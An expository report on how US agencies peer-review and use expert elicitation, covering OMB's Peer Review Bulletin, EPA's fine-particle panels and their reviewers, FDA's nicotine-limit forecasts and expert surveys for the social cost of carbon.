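In August 2006, EPA sent a draft of its fine-particle elicitation to six outside reviewers. OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review*, issued in December 2004 and published in January 2005, sets the minimum rules for such reviews. The Bulletin covers most federal science that affects policy but does not mention elicitation. Agencies therefore have to work out from its general definitions whether an expert's probability needs review and how reviewers can assess a number that no data can confirm.

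### Legal basis and main duties

The Bulletin's main legal basis is the Information Quality Act, which Congress passed in December 2000 as a section of a spending law. Congress told OMB to write guidelines for "ensuring and maximizing the quality, objectivity, utility and integrity" of the information that agencies publish. OMB issued general guidelines in 2002. It added peer-review rules because some agencies had no review policy and others did not always follow theirs. The peer-review rules also bind independent commissions such as the NRC.

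The basic duties apply to influential scientific information, which OMB defines as information that will have "a clear and substantial impact" on important public policies or private decisions. Stricter duties apply to a highly influential scientific assessment, which is one that could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, is novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or is of significant interest to other agencies. Either the agency or the head of OIRA, OMB's regulatory office, can decide that an assessment qualifies, so an agency cannot always avoid the stricter duties by placing its own work in the lower category.

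| Subject | Influential scientific information | Added for highly influential assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Reviewers took no part in producing the work | The agency's own scientists may not review it, with one rare exception |
| Conflicts of interest | For work tied to a regulation, the agency examines reviewers' financial ties to regulated companies, other interested parties and itself | Same |
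| Repeat reviewers | The agency should rotate members of standing panels | The agency avoids using a reviewer again unless that person is essential |
| Charge (the written instructions to reviewers) | The agency publishes it | It also goes into the review report, with each reviewer's credentials |
| Public participation | Optional | Public comment and a public meeting, where feasible |
| Agency's response | The agency publishes any response it writes | The agency must respond in writing and give reasons |

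Reviewers advise on the science. The agency may reject their advice, and it makes the policy decisions, such as how much uncertainty is acceptable. An agency can skip its own review if it relies on the main findings of a National Academy of Sciences report, which OMB presumes to have been adequately reviewed. OMB trusts journal review less. Publication may be enough, but an agency may need further review if the journal's reviewers did not consider, for example, how uncertain a finding was.

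Nobody can sue an agency for breaking these rules, because OMB wrote them for internal management and disclaimed any enforceable right. In 2006 a federal appeals court held, in a case brought by the Salt Institute, that the Information Quality Act doesn't give private parties an enforceable right to accurate information either. The rules can still matter in court. An agency that bases a regulation on influential science must put the review report in the administrative record, which judges use to assess the regulation, and certify there that it followed the Bulletin. A company challenging the regulation can then quote the reviewers' criticisms.

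### Which elicited numbers need review

The strongest reason to apply the Bulletin to elicitation is its definition of a scientific assessment, which includes any evaluation of a body of knowledge that "applies best professional judgment to bridge uncertainties in the available information". This fairly describes what EPA's twelve experts did with more than 150 papers. An elicitation would also probably count as highly influential even when little money is at stake, because OMB says that an assessment's method, as well as its conclusions, can be novel or precedent-setting. An agency using elicitation in a field for the first time would struggle to argue that its method was routine.

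The rules exclude information that an agency clearly presents as "someone's opinion rather than fact or the agency's views". The exclusion would probably have applied if EPA had only published a table showing that Expert K gave a 35 percent probability that fine particles cause deaths, labeled as his opinion. But EPA ran each expert's distribution through its own benefits model and reported the resulting deaths and dollars in a regulatory impact analysis (RIA). Those results were the agency's calculations, even with the inputs labeled as opinions. An average of the experts' judgments fits the exclusion even less, because the agency chooses the weights.

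Whether an agency must arrange peer review depends more on how it uses an elicitation than on who produced it. OMB does not directly apply the Bulletin to studies that companies, consultants or universities supply to the government. If a university publishes an elicitation and a trade group sends it to an agency as a comment on a proposed rule, the agency need not arrange a review unless the numbers are influential and it plans to publish them as a basis for its own findings. OMB repeated in 2019 that the Bulletin applies when agencies use outside data or models to support their policies. EPA's studies were a simpler case because the agency paid a contractor, Industrial Economics, to do them.

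The exemption for RIAs is the hardest clause to interpret. OMB exempts the analysis itself because other agencies and OMB already review it before publication, but the exemption does not cover "underlying data and analytical models". Expert judgments are not data in the usual sense, and an agency that wanted to avoid a review could argue that a set of percentiles is not a model either. It could cite the Bulletin's introduction, which refers more narrowly to "original data and formal analytic models". The better reading is that an elicited concentration-response coefficient is part of the model that turns cleaner air into avoided deaths, since the model cannot produce an estimate without it. The definition of scientific information also lists analyses and assessments alongside data, so OMB plainly did not mean to limit review to measurements.

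The exemption still means that outside reviewers see how the agency obtained the experts' judgments, but the agency doesn't have to show them how the RIA uses those judgments. An agency could pass its peer review with twelve separate distributions and then feature the one that best supports its rule. It would be up to OMB and the other agencies, which are part of the same administration, to catch this.

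### Experts on the panel cannot be the reviewers

In an elicitation, a panel of outside experts supplies the judgments, and other outside experts review the study afterward. The Bulletin bars anyone who helped to produce a work from reviewing it, so no panelist can be a reviewer. For example, Arden Pope could give EPA his estimate of deaths from particle pollution, but he could not then review the study that contained it.

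The Bulletin's conflict-of-interest rules apply only to reviewers. OMB set no comparable standard for elicitation panelists, although they have more influence on the numbers. EPA's task force on elicitation tried to fill this gap in 2011, writing that an agency must choose panelists who have no conflict of interest, meaning a financial stake in the outcome, and who do not appear to lack impartiality, for financial or other reasons. The second condition is hard to meet in a small field, where the people who know the evidence best often produced it, as Pope and Douglas Dockery of the 2006 panel did.

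Peer reviewers cannot repair a badly chosen panel. They can only point out the problem, and by then the interviews are over.

### The review of the 2004 pilot

The Bulletin took effect on June 16, 2005, too late to apply to EPA's pilot study of five experts, but EPA had the pilot reviewed anyway. RTI International, a research contractor, collected the reviews, which Mansfield summarized in *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (July 30, 2004). The four reviewers were Douglas Crawford-Brown of the University of North Carolina, Christopher Frey of North Carolina State University, Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon and David Stieb of Health Canada. They considered the pilot defensible at least as a first step. Crawford-Brown thought EPA was underselling the pilot, which he considered close to good enough for a regulatory benefits analysis.

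EPA had already used the pilot's results in the analysis supporting its rule on non-road diesel engines, which it published on June 29, a month before Mansfield's summary. Under the Bulletin, the peer review would have had to come before publication unless the head of the agency had a compelling reason to postpone the review.

The reviewers wanted the experts to meet before and after the interviews. They worried about anchoring, because some experts had given a central estimate before their extremes. They also objected to how EPA had combined the answers. Mansfield reports that the pilot averaged the experts' values, which Crawford-Brown understood to mean averaging their 5th percentiles, then their medians, and so on. He and Frey wanted EPA to average the probabilities instead.

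The two ways of averaging can give very different results. Suppose one expert is certain that the coefficient lies between 0 and 0.2 percent, and another is certain that it lies between 1.0 and 1.2 percent. Averaging their percentiles gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 percent, which both experts consider impossible. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50 percent chance to each expert's range. Percentile averaging therefore hides the disagreement and makes the result look more certain than either the experts or the evidence would justify. Frey pointed out that percentile averaging in effect assumes perfect correlation between the experts.

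Morgan preferred not to combine the experts at all. EPA adopted both the workshops and Morgan's approach in 2006.

### The six reviewers of 2006

Crawford-Brown, Morgan and Stieb also reviewed the 2006 study. The new reviewers were John Evans, a risk analyst with long ties to Harvard; Thomas Wallsten, a psychologist who had run EPA's lead elicitations in the 1980s; and Warner North, a risk consultant. RTI asked the reviewers mainly whether EPA had followed best practice and described the results accurately, and only secondarily how useful the conclusions were. *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) summarizes the reviews and includes them in full.

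All six praised the study highly. Morgan called it "a first-rate piece of work", and Evans thought it "far superior to any previous analysis of this topic". But at least four of them had ties to expert elicitation or to the people who ran the study. EPA's task force lists three established approaches to eliciting probabilities from experts, and Wallsten, North and Morgan had each helped to develop one of them. Evans had served on the National Research Council committee that recommended elicitation to EPA. He had also supervised the doctorate of Katherine Walker, who led the interviews, and had consulted for Industrial Economics. He disclosed these ties at the start of his review and assumed that EPA already knew of them.

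The Bulletin allows a reviewer with a conflict when the agency needs that person's expertise, and suggests disclosure. It is stricter about repeat reviewers of highly influential assessments. Half of the 2006 reviewers had reviewed the pilot, which would be hard to defend under that rule unless nobody else had their knowledge. But they could tell whether EPA had answered their earlier criticisms. The six reviews are good evidence that EPA carried out the method well, but weaker evidence that the method gives accurate numbers, because most of the reviewers had already accepted it.

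North, the most cautious, worried that choosing panelists by their publications favors scientists who believe the effects are large, and would have liked at least one well-known skeptic. Crawford-Brown raised the related problem that journals publish positive findings more readily than negative ones. He thought EPA's choice was reasonable, but said the panel might be perceived like a climate panel with no skeptics. Stieb suggested including government scientists who evaluate evidence for air standards but do not produce it.

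Mansfield and Patil also record sharp disagreement about EPA's decision to let each expert either include his doubts about causation in his distribution or state them separately. The reviewers' advice was:

- Stieb wanted to make every expert state the two separately, because nobody can disentangle them afterward.
- Evans was uneasy about separating them at all.
- Crawford-Brown liked the choice, but wanted some experts to answer both ways so that EPA could compare the results.
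- Morgan was not sure that he understood what including the doubts meant.

EPA could not follow all of this advice. The requirement for a written response is useful here because the agency has to state which reviewer it disagrees with and why.

Two reviewers also tried to limit how EPA used the numbers. Crawford-Brown did not generally think that expert judgment was "a proper sole basis for characterizing uncertainty". North did not want EPA to cite the study in federal court as a principal basis for an air standard, and he wanted more research and debate before the agency used elicitation for decisions with multibillion-dollar consequences. But he wanted EPA to calculate the expected number of avoided deaths for each expert, or at least for Experts E and K, who disagreed the most, and to estimate the value of further research.

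The review also ran late. RTI asked for comments by September 13, but Stieb dated his September 18, Evans September 20, Morgan September 22 and North September 25. RTI's summary followed on September 29. Industrial Economics had already dated its final report September 21, the day EPA announced its new particle standards. Unless Morgan and North sent their comments informally beforehand, the final report could not have reflected them.

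OMB requires agencies to have influential information peer-reviewed before they publish it, and a review is complete only when the agency has considered and addressed the comments. In October, after all the reviews had arrived, EPA published the RIA that used the elicitation results. It could therefore say that the analysis met the requirement, though the case is weaker for the elicitation report itself. The Bulletin also advises agencies to get reviews before they announce their regulatory options, while there is still time to correct mistakes. EPA chose the standards while the reviewers were still writing. This probably made no difference to the decision, because the law did not let EPA base the standards on costs and benefits, but late reviews could affect a rule that depends on the elicited number.

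### What a reviewer can check

OMB wants reviewers to separate scientific facts from professional judgments and, where appropriate, to advise whether the judgments are reasonable. This is awkward for an elicitation, because a reviewer who thinks that Expert K's 35 percent is too low is giving a thirteenth expert opinion, without the briefing book, workshop or interview that the other twelve had. Reviewers can be more useful by checking whether each expert's numbers follow from his reasons and are consistent with one another.

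Stieb tried to reproduce the experts' arithmetic from the interview summaries. Expert A had taken his 95 percent confidence interval from two studies. For a rise of 10 µg/m³, one found 0.4 percent more deaths and the other 37 percent more. For a rise of 1 µg/m³, the larger result comes to

ln(1.37) / 10 = 0.0315, or about 3.15 percent.

Stieb rounded at intermediate steps and got 3.3 percent for Expert A's upper value, which the report gave as 2.9 percent. He could not explain the difference.

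The likely explanation is that the report listed the 5th and 95th percentiles, whereas the ends of a 95 percent interval are the 2.5th and 97.5th. A bell curve with 95 percent of its probability between 0.04 and 3.15 percent has a 5th percentile of 0.29, a median of 1.6 and a 95th percentile of 2.9, which are exactly the values in the report. Stieb's complaint was still reasonable, because readers should not have to work this out. He also noticed that the lower study had measured larger particles as well as fine ones, and could not tell whether Expert A had adjusted for that.

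Morgan looked at the shapes of the distributions. Expert B had given 0.2 percent as his 5th percentile, 0.5 as his 25th and 1.2 as his median. This puts 20 percent of the probability between 0.2 and 0.5 and 25 percent between 0.5 and 1.2, so the average probability density is almost twice as high in the lower interval. Morgan thought Expert B probably had not meant this and suggested that EPA ask him. It may have been deliberate, though, since Expert B had lowered his 25th percentile to allow for a real effect of sulfur dioxide. If sulfur dioxide causes some of the deaths, the particles cause fewer, and a second cluster of low values makes sense. Expert B's 5th percentile and median were the same in the final report.

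Wallsten suggested another test of consistency. The experts had described how risk changes with concentration and had also estimated the national effect of cleaner air. EPA could calculate the national effect from their descriptions and compare it with their direct estimates. He thought the descriptions might be more useful anyway, because they required the experts to keep fewer things in mind at once.

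Reviewers also considered whether the experts' ranges were too narrow. Crawford-Brown expected people to be overconfident and noted that the ranges were only slightly wider than the two main studies' confidence intervals, even though those intervals reflect only random error. He called this the study's one major limitation and wanted EPA to show future panels how often later measurements of a pollutant's effect had fallen outside earlier intervals.

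Reviewers cannot assess other parts of an elicitation unless they were there. Crawford-Brown repeatedly noted that he could judge the design of the workshops and interviews but not how the staff had conducted them. His verdict on the second workshop was "yes in structure, and indeterminate with respect to actual execution". He also wondered whether experts who corrected their interview summaries had improved their reasoning after the fact. If so, reviewers would be assessing reasoning that had not produced the experts' estimates. Agencies could reduce this problem by giving reviewers recordings or letting them observe some interviews, much as the seismic hazard committee had advised for the most complex studies. Early review also helps because reviewers can get ambiguous questions changed before the interviews.

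More material helps only if reviewers have time to read it. Morgan wrote that he had been "swamped" and had not read the twelve interview summaries, which contained most of the experts' reasoning.

The reviewers disagreed about whether EPA should have tested the experts with seed questions. In a postscript, Evans urged the agency to reconsider its refusal. In his experience, experts who know the science equally well differ greatly in how well they turn their knowledge into probabilities, and without a test, those who do this poorly may distort any combined judgment. North supported EPA's refusal. Seed questions would have given all six reviewers a direct measure of the experts' performance. Without them, the reviewers could say only that the procedure was sound and the answers were coherent.

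### Limits on panels and meetings

Two older laws affect who takes part in an elicitation and whether they meet. One is the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires OMB's approval to question more than nine people outside the federal government. EPA's task force warned that getting this approval can add substantial time and cost. In 2006 EPA used more than nine experts so that it could include toxicology and medicine, but North still thought that epidemiologists had too much weight.

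A limit of nine probably costs little in precision. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler showed in 1985 how quickly extra experts lose their value when their errors are correlated. If every pair of experts has the same correlation ρ, then n experts are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine experts are worth 1.8 independent experts, twelve are worth about 1.85, and a hundred are worth about 1.98. The formula also shows why diversity is more valuable than numbers. With a correlation of 0.2, nine experts are worth about 3.5. An agency with nine places would therefore do better to fill some of them from fields that use different evidence than to seek approval for a larger panel from the same field.

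Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, a group that gives the government collective advice generally needs a charter, a balanced membership and open meetings. EPA's task force noted that asking a group of experts for one joint judgment may bring the panel under this law, so interviewing experts separately has a legal advantage as well as a psychological one. The law also affects reviewers. In 2004 and 2006, EPA's contractor obtained separate written reviews, which are faster than a public panel. However, OMB prefers panels when time and money allow, because reviewers can learn from each other, and it wants public meetings for highly influential assessments where feasible.

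An agency can get both by using a standing advisory committee that already meets the legal requirements, such as EPA's Science Advisory Board. The board's advice on the pilot led EPA to ask about short-term and long-term exposure in one question. North had been among the advisers who wanted EPA to study why the experts disagreed before combining their judgments.

The board also reviewed the EPA task force's white paper on elicitation. EPA released the draft in January 2009, the board reported on January 21, 2010, and the final version came out in August 2011. The paper stayed unofficial because EPA had not formally consulted a range of people inside and outside the agency. It makes peer review part of good practice but lets panelists choose whether to answer the reviewers. It also advises against elicitation when an issue is more political than technical or when the people affected would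 not accept the results, and peer review is unlikely to solve either problem.

### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, on May 23, 2025. The order added duties for agencies that use influential scientific information but did not amend the Peer Review Bulletin. It defines gold standard science by nine qualities, including reproducibility, transparency, openness about error and uncertainty, falsifiable hypotheses, unbiased peer review, and no conflicts of interest. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy sent agencies guidance on the order that June.

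Elicitation meets some of these standards more easily than others. A well-documented study is transparent and another team could repeat its procedure, but a different panel may give a different answer. Whether anyone can prove an elicited number false depends on the quantity. Later studies of large populations could test the experts' estimates for fine particles, but no plausible record of reactor operation could test a pipe-break frequency of one in a hundred million a year. Seed questions, which test the experts themselves, would be the nearest substitute.

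Agencies must also publish the data, analyses and models behind influential information. The NRC and EPA already publish individual experts' distributions under labels such as "Expert A." The order does not settle whether agencies must publish interview transcripts or reveal which expert gave which answer, and practitioners have long disagreed on this.

The order requires agencies to document uncertainty and show how it carries through their models. A simulation that draws on a whole elicited distribution does this, which favors elicited distributions over single estimates. However, agencies may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires it or the assumptions are otherwise pertinent to the action. If one expert's high estimate dominates an arithmetic mean, an opponent of the rule could call that estimate a highly unlikely assumption. The agency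 would have a better answer if it had published the reasons for the estimate and shown the result with and without it.

The order gives private parties no right to sue, as is usual for executive orders. Agency heads handle alleged violations through internal processes overseen by a senior appointee. Many scientists objected that this lets political officials decide what counts as sound science. An official could use this power to reject an elicitation that peer reviewers had approved.

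## Two recent uses: FDA's nicotine proposal and EPA's climate-damage estimate

EPA based its main estimates of deaths from fine particles on cohort studies and showed the experts' answers beside them as a measure of uncertainty. In two later cases, agencies used elicited judgments in their main estimates. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used a panel's forecasts of smokers' behavior to calculate how many deaths a limit on nicotine would prevent. EPA used forecasts of economic growth and emissions, some reaching to 2300, to put a dollar value on the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide. Both agencies had related data, but none on the exact quantities they needed.

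### Seven experts on an untried rule

Nicotine keeps people smoking, but other substances in the smoke cause most of the harm. FDA's proposed rule, *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (January 2025), would cap nicotine in cigarettes and some other burned tobacco products at 0.70 milligrams per gram of tobacco. Ordinary cigarettes contain more than twenty times as much. The cap would not apply to e-cigarettes, smokeless tobacco, hookah tobacco or premium cigars.

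No country has enforced such a limit. New Zealand passed one in 2022 but repealed it in 2024, before it took effect. Researchers have given very-low-nicotine cigarettes to volunteers in randomized trials, but the volunteers could still buy ordinary cigarettes, and most did. Biochemical tests in two studies suggested that at least 60 percent and 78 percent of volunteers had not kept to the cigarettes they were given. The trials therefore cannot show directly what smokers would do if shops sold nothing stronger.

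FDA hired Industrial Economics, the firm that ran EPA's fine-particle elicitations, to ask experts instead. FDA's *Methodological Approach to Modeling the Potential Impact of a Nicotine Product Standard* (2023) describes the work. In 2015 the firm searched the literature on tobacco science and policy, ranked the authors by h-index (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work), and recruited eight experts in that order. In 2018 it invited the same eight back, and seven took part; the eighth had retired. Two of the seven worked in the same department at New York University. All had to certify that they had no conflict of interest.

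The experts answered five questions, each for the year after the limit took effect and again for later years:

- what share of smokers would quit cigarettes;
- what share of those quitters would take up a product that the limit does not cover;
- what share of the remaining smokers would add such a product;
- how far the rate at which people start smoking would fall;
- what share of the people deterred from smoking would start on another product instead.

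For each question, the experts gave a minimum and maximum, then worked inward through the percentiles to the median, an order meant to reduce anchoring. The interviews took place online, one expert at a time.

The firm ran a shorter process in 2018 than in 2015. It skipped the training, because the experts had already had it, and held one workshop instead of three. Dropping the final workshop may have mattered, since six of the eight experts had changed their numbers after it in 2015. To limit anchoring, the firm told the experts not to look at their old answers. This was only partly effective, because at the 2018 workshop they discussed *Potential Public Health Effects of Reducing Nicotine Levels in Cigarettes* (Apelberg et al., 2018), a paper by FDA staff and others that had used the 2015 panel's answers as its inputs.

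The table shows some of the 2018 answers, in percent. The fourth column is a rough calculation from each expert's medians that ignores deaths and new smokers. For Expert 3, it is 0.935 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.59.

| Expert | Smokers who quit in the first year: median (5th to 95th percentile) | Smokers who quit in each later year: median | Original smokers still smoking after ten years | Fall in the rate of starting to smoke, first-year median | Deterred people who start another product, first-year median |
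|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 (25 to 75) | 50 | under 1 | 70 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 (6 to 20) | 15 | 21 | 25 | 65 |
| 3 | 6.5 (4 to 9.5) | 5 | 59 | 50 | 80 |
| 4 | 47.5 (25 to 65) | 47.5 | under 1 | 72.5 | 30 |
| 5 | 60 (30 to 80) | 50 | under 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 6 | 28.5 (7 to 53.5) | 18.5 | 11 | 70 | 65 |
| 7 | 50 (20 to 80) | 50 | under 1 | 75 | 10 |

All seven experts expected the limit to make more people quit and fewer start, but their estimates of quitting differed widely. Expert 3 thought at most 10 percent of smokers would quit in the first year, while Experts 1, 4 and 5 thought at least 20 percent would. The experts agreed more closely on how many fewer people would start smoking, with five medians between 70 and 80 percent. They disagreed most about what young people deterred from smoking would do instead. Experts 3 and 7 even disagreed about the trend. Expert 3 thought changing social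 norms would put young people off every form of tobacco, while Expert 7 thought the industry would invent products they liked better.

FDA's "median" estimate of first-year quitting, 36 percent, is the average of the seven experts' medians. The middle of the seven is 47.5 percent, and no expert's median lies between 28.5 and 47.5 percent.

### From the panel to 4.3 million deaths

FDA put these answers into a model that divides the US population by age, sex and tobacco use. The model has nine tobacco-use groups, based on whether people are never, current or former smokers and never, current or former users of products that don't burn, such as e-cigarettes. In each simulated year, some people move between groups and some die, with smokers dying at higher rates. FDA ran the model to 2100 with and without the limit and counted the difference in tobacco deaths as the benefit.

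In the scenario with the nicotine limit, the experts' answers determine how many people quit, switch and start. FDA drew 1,000 sets of values from each expert's distributions and pooled the 7,000 results, which gave each expert equal weight. Each run used only one expert's answers, so one expert's view of quitting was never combined with another's view of switching.

| Result, in millions | Median | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
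|---|---|---|---|
| Extra people who quit in the first year | 12.9 | 0.8 | 24.8 |
| People who never start smoking, by 2100 | 47.6 | 12.6 | 64.1 |
| Deaths avoided by 2060 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Deaths avoided by 2100 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 |

The estimates of first-year quitting vary widely, but the median estimate of deaths prevented by 2100 is close to the top of its range. Whether 30 or 60 percent of smokers quit each year, hardly any are left after a decade, and the limit cannot prevent more deaths than smoking would have caused. Many people keep smoking for long only if quitting is as slow as Expert 3 expected. The experts' wide disagreement about speed therefore produces a narrow range for deaths prevented, apart from a long tail of low results.

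FDA chose the median as its main estimate because the results were skewed. The low results have no equally extreme high ones to balance them, so the mean number of deaths avoided must be below the median of 4.3 million. A cost-benefit analysis normally needs the mean. Using the median made the rule look somewhat better than the panel's answers justified, though probably not enough to matter, because the estimated benefits were so large. At the time of the proposal, FDA put them above $1.1 trillion a year over the first 40 years, according to Consultant360, a medical news site. If benefits fall in proportion to the years of life gained, they would still be about $200 billion a year at the 5th percentile.

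Inputs that did not come from the experts affected the estimate of deaths avoided more than the experts' answers did. The 2015 panel's median estimates of quitting in the first year averaged 25 percent, and the 2018 paper that used its answers estimated more than 8 million deaths avoided by 2100, a figure the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids also gives. The later panel expected more quitting, yet the estimate fell by almost half. Fewer Americans smoked by then, which left fewer deaths to prevent, and FDA had moved the assumed starting date to 2027 and updated its death rates.

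### Weak points in the estimate

The main question could be read in two ways. The interviewers asked what percentage of smokers "would quit smoking cigarettes" in the year after the limit took effect. FDA describes the same number in its model as the fraction who quit "as a result of" the limit, which excludes people who would have quit anyway. There would be about 1.6 million of them that year, or roughly 6 percent of smokers. Whether they are counted hardly matters for an expert who answered 50 percent, but it matters a great deal for Expert 3, who answered 6.5 percent. The limit would roughly double the rate of quitting if that answer excludes them, and barely change it if the answer includes them.

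Smokers who use nicotine gum, patches or sprays quit at 1.5 to 2.5 times the usual rate, and low-nicotine cigarettes seemed to help at least as much in trials among people who wanted to quit. FDA therefore considered an alternative estimate in which the quitting rate doubles, to about 12 percent a year. The panel's average was three times that. FDA preferred the panel's estimate because the trial volunteers could easily get normal cigarettes, and it called the doubling very likely a lower bound. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on how hard normal cigarettes would be to get once they were illegal.

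FDA asked the experts to assume that people would comply with the rule, then tested the effect of an illicit market separately. It assumed that 3.8, 5.9 or 21 percent of the smokers who would have quit would buy illegal full-strength cigarettes instead, and reduced the quitting rates accordingly. At the highest figure, a quitting rate of 50 percent a year becomes 39.5 percent. But in the model, people who turn to the illicit market have the same chance of quitting the next year, so after ten years fewer than 1 in 100 of them would still smoke. An illegal market that kept a fifth of smokers permanently would lower the estimate much more than this test does.

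The panel's answers will also be nine years old by 2027, and the market has changed since 2018. The 2018 questionnaire divided the alternatives into premium cigars, hookah tobacco, smokeless tobacco and e-cigarettes. FDA's model now includes nicotine pouches, which few Americans used in 2018. The model also assumes that all these products carry the mortality risk of smokeless tobacco, about 12 percent of the extra risk from smoking, because nobody has followed e-cigarette users for long enough to measure theirs. Since the experts expected more than half of quitters to switch to other products, that assumption affects the estimated number of deaths avoided almost as directly as their answers do.

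### Comments, review and status

The public had until September 15, 2025, to comment. Bloomberg Government's *Cigarette Nicotine Cuts Proposed in Last-Minute FDA Rule* reported that major tobacco companies opposed the rule. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the government, objected to the cost to farmers and manufacturers. Its *Advocacy Files Comment Letter on FDA's Nicotine Yield Proposed Rule* (2025) notes that FDA predicted small tobacco farms and manufacturers would have to close or move their land, workers and capital into something else. That objection is about costs and who bears them, so it does not depend on whether the experts' estimates are right.

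Journals had peer-reviewed two papers on the model, a 2015 paper on its design and Apelberg's paper. Neither review could have covered the 2018 answers, which produced the figures in the proposal. OMB's Peer Review Bulletin allows an agency to rely on journal review where it is adequate, but new judgments that raise the central estimate of quitting by almost half are hard to treat as already reviewed. Outside readers can also catch simple errors, such as the one in FDA's document, which gives 427,800 deaths from secondhand smoke avoided by 2100 in its text and 409,100 in its table. Only the table matches the final model results.

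FDA said it would refer the proposal to its Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee, a standing panel of outside experts. The administration changed four days after publication. The proposed limit has no legal force unless FDA issues a final rule, and until a government somewhere enforces such a limit, nobody can compare the elicited forecasts with what smokers do.

### Growth and emissions to 2300

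The social cost of carbon is the damage, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Analysts run a model of the economy and climate twice, once with a small amount of extra emissions, and convert the difference in future damage into today's money. Agencies then multiply the cost per ton by the tons a rule would avoid. Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that the calculation has to cover two or three centuries, but most projections of population, income and emissions stop at 2100.

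Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) describe the government's earlier approach in *The Social Cost of Carbon*. The government took five scenarios from a modeling exercise and treated them as equally likely, although their creators had not assigned them probabilities. It then extended them to 2300 by assuming that population and income growth would fall in a straight line to zero. In 2017 a National Academies committee objected that the government had given no reason for either choice, and recommended combining statistical methods with expert elicitation.

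Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, followed that advice. It used statistical models for population, because past trends are a fair guide to future population. It adjusted a statistical model of economic growth with a survey of experts, because a model fitted to one century of data may understate how much growth could vary over the next three. An earlier survey of economists had found a wider range of possible growth than standard climate scenarios allowed. The institute relied mainly on experts for emissions, because future emissions depend on technologies and laws with no historical precedent.

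About ten specialists took part in each survey. The growth experts gave percentiles for income per person in rich countries at dates from 2050 to 2300. The emissions experts gave percentiles for greenhouse gas emissions over the same period and estimated how emissions would change if the economy grew faster or slower. They also had to allow for the climate policies they expected governments to adopt, because the calculation is based on the most likely future without the rule under study.

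Small differences in annual growth make a very large difference to income by 2300. At 1 percent a year, income per person would be 16 times its 2020 level, and at 2 percent it would be 256 times. The growth forecast affects the social cost of carbon less than these figures suggest, because a richer world has more to lose but economists also discount future losses more heavily if the people who suffer them will be richer. In EPA's central case, the discount rate is 0.2 percent plus 1.24 times the growth rate.

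| Growth a year | Damage in 2200 | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $6.00 | 1.44 percent | 46 cents |
| 2 percent | $35.32 | 2.68 percent | 30 cents |

A sixfold difference in damage shrinks to about a 1.5-fold difference. This makes the estimate less sensitive to errors by the growth panel, provided that damage rises roughly in proportion to income. Errors in the emissions forecasts are not offset in this way.

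### Seed questions and weights

One of Rennert's co-authors, Roger Cooke, developed the best-known form of performance weighting. The surveys followed his method, so interviewers tested each expert with seed questions before asking about the distant future. FDA's nicotine panel had no such test. Industrial Economics gave the 2015 members practice questions with known answers, but only as training.

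The team then adjusted the probabilities of the statistical model's simulated futures until, as a group, they matched the weighted distribution for growth. The team also gave each future an emissions path drawn from the emissions experts' judgments and consistent with its growth. As a result, growth and emissions are correlated across the thousands of futures run through the climate model.

Scores on seed questions can show that an expert gives well-calibrated ranges for facts about the present or recent past, but they cannot show whether that skill carries over to forecasts of income in 2300.

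### EPA's use of the projections, and its withdrawal

EPA used the Resources for the Future projections in its new estimates, according to the website *Technical Elements*. It published the estimates in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), a supplement to the regulatory impact analysis for a rule on methane from oil and gas wells. The central estimate for carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 rose from an interim $51 a ton to $190. Most of the increase came from a lower discount rate and new research on damage. The expert surveys contributed less to the increase, but every estimate in the report depended on them.

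The draft went through peer review and public comment. EPA (2023) told the reviewers that the new socioeconomic and emissions inputs were among the changes consistent with the National Academies' advice. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), the economist Maureen Cropper wrote that the report "represents a huge advance" and had met all of the National Academies' short-term recommendations. Cropper and Richard Newell, the head of Resources for the Future and a co-author of the projections, had co-chaired the committee that made those recommendations. Another co-author, William Pizer, had been a member. As with EPA's fine-particle study, people who had recommended elicitation went on to carry it out or judge it, so Cropper's praise is weak evidence that the committee's advice was right.

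President Trump's Executive Order 14154 of January 20, 2025, disbanded the federal working group on the social cost of carbon and told EPA to consider dropping the calculation. The order called the calculation politicized and poorly supported by evidence, but did not mention the expert surveys. In May 2025 OMB told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. In February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for its limits on emissions from cars. The projections remain available to researchers and states, but federal rules no longer use them.

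### How the two cases differ

FDA's panel made forecasts that could soon be checked. If the limit took effect, a national survey a year later would show whether Expert 3 or Expert 5 was closer, and FDA could correct its model. The growth panel's forecasts can't be checked until 2050 at the earliest, and its forecast for 2300 can't be checked in the lifetime of any official who relies on it. Yet only the climate team tested its experts. FDA's contractor could have asked its panel how many smokers quit after a past tax increase or after another country banned menthol, which are similar to the question FDA needed answered.

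FDA also relied on its experts more heavily than EPA did. EPA's experts supplied background projections that other models used to calculate the damage from an extra ton of emissions, and those models had their own evidence from physics, agriculture and public health. FDA's experts supplied the effect of the nicotine limit itself. Without their answers, FDA's model would project the same outcomes with and without the limit, and so no lives saved. An agency in FDA's position has to defend its panel as it would defend a clinical trial, because if a court or company rejects the panel's answers, the only remaining estimate of benefits is the much smaller one from the trials.

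## How accurate elicited judgments have been

Agencies turn to elicitation when they lack data, which leaves them little to check the experts' answers against. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, say this is why the accuracy of such judgments is hard to measure. Sometimes the answer becomes known later, as it partly did for fine particles, but one answer is weak evidence of how accurate an expert is. An expert who gave a 5 percent chance to something that then happened may have been badly wrong or just unlucky.

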